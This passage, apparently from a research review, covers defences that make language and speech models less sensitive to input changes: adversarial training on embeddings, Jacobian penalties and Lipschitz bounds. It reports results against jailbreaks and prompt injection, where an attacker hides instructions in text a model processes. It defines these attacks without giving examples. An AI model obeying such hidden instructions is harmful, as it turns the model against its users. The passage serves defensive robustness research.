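The method saves no computation. One epoch of Whisper-Medium took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 with plain adversarial fine-tuning and 5.20 with the full method. Nafez and colleagues did not test a penalty on clean recordings alone, so their results show that a penalty can strengthen adversarial fine-tuning but do not show whether a penalty can replace it.

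### Adversarial training on embeddings

Much of the work on language model embeddings uses adversarial training instead of a derivative penalty. One aim is to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Searching for such prompts during training takes a lot of computation, so continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings with PGD instead.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on embedding perturbations protects against attacks that use real text. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which it considerably improved robustness to text attacks and was orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for prompts. But *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions on Llama-3.1-8B against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. The attacks succeeded 2.2% to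 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text examples. Similarly, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training on embedding perturbations did not reliably help against injected content.

Like the speech penalty, the one in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) supplements adversarial training. It penalises the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. Their theory, which covers a simplified linear transformer, supports keeping these values from being very large or very small. In tests with six language models and six jailbreak attacks, the penalty improved the trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

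### Penalties during pretraining

Three studies controlled sensitivity from the start of training, all in fairly small models. In *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026) derived a penalty from the Jacobian of an attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens. The penalty grows sharply as the layer approaches a point where small changes have unstable effects. They trained a model with 27.5 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with and without the penalty.

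The penalty barely changed perplexity on clean text, which was 15.57 with it and 15.53 without. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Under the strongest random noise on the embeddings, perplexity rose by a factor of 365 with the penalty and 776 without. That is a large relative improvement, but the penalised model's perplexity was still around 5,700, not far below the 8,192 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give.

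In the other two studies, lower sensitivity came with a clear loss of accuracy. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) applied a Jacobian penalty to a 3.4-million-parameter transformer trained on simulated physical signals converted to tokens. The strongest penalty raised a stability score from 0.467 to 0.491 but increased prediction loss from 0.81 to 1.07.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used a hard limit instead of a penalty. They constrained the weights so that any change to the input could alter the output by at most a fixed multiple of the change's size. With that multiple set to 10, a 145-million-parameter model reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a multiple of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The model's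 true sensitivity may be far lower, because multiplying the limits of many layers gives a very loose bound. Their adversarial test used a small image classifier, so it doesn't show whether the method protects against attacks on text.

Penalties can also be added after pretraining, during reinforcement learning. *RobustVLA* (2025) trains a model that chooses actions based on images and instructions, and penalises the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the observation. It caps the squared gradient norm to keep the penalty from becoming too large. Above the cap, however, the penalty is constant, so it does not reduce the gradient for the inputs to which the model is most sensitive.

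None of these studies compares adding a smoothness penalty to a pretrained language or speech model with using the same penalty throughout pretraining. The closest evidence concerns adversarial training without such a penalty. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that early exposure to adversarial examples strengthened defences, particularly in larger models, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Fu and Wang cite a 2025 result by Kumano and colleagues that adversarially pretrained transformers can remain robust on new tasks without further adversarial training. Both results favour starting adversarial training early.
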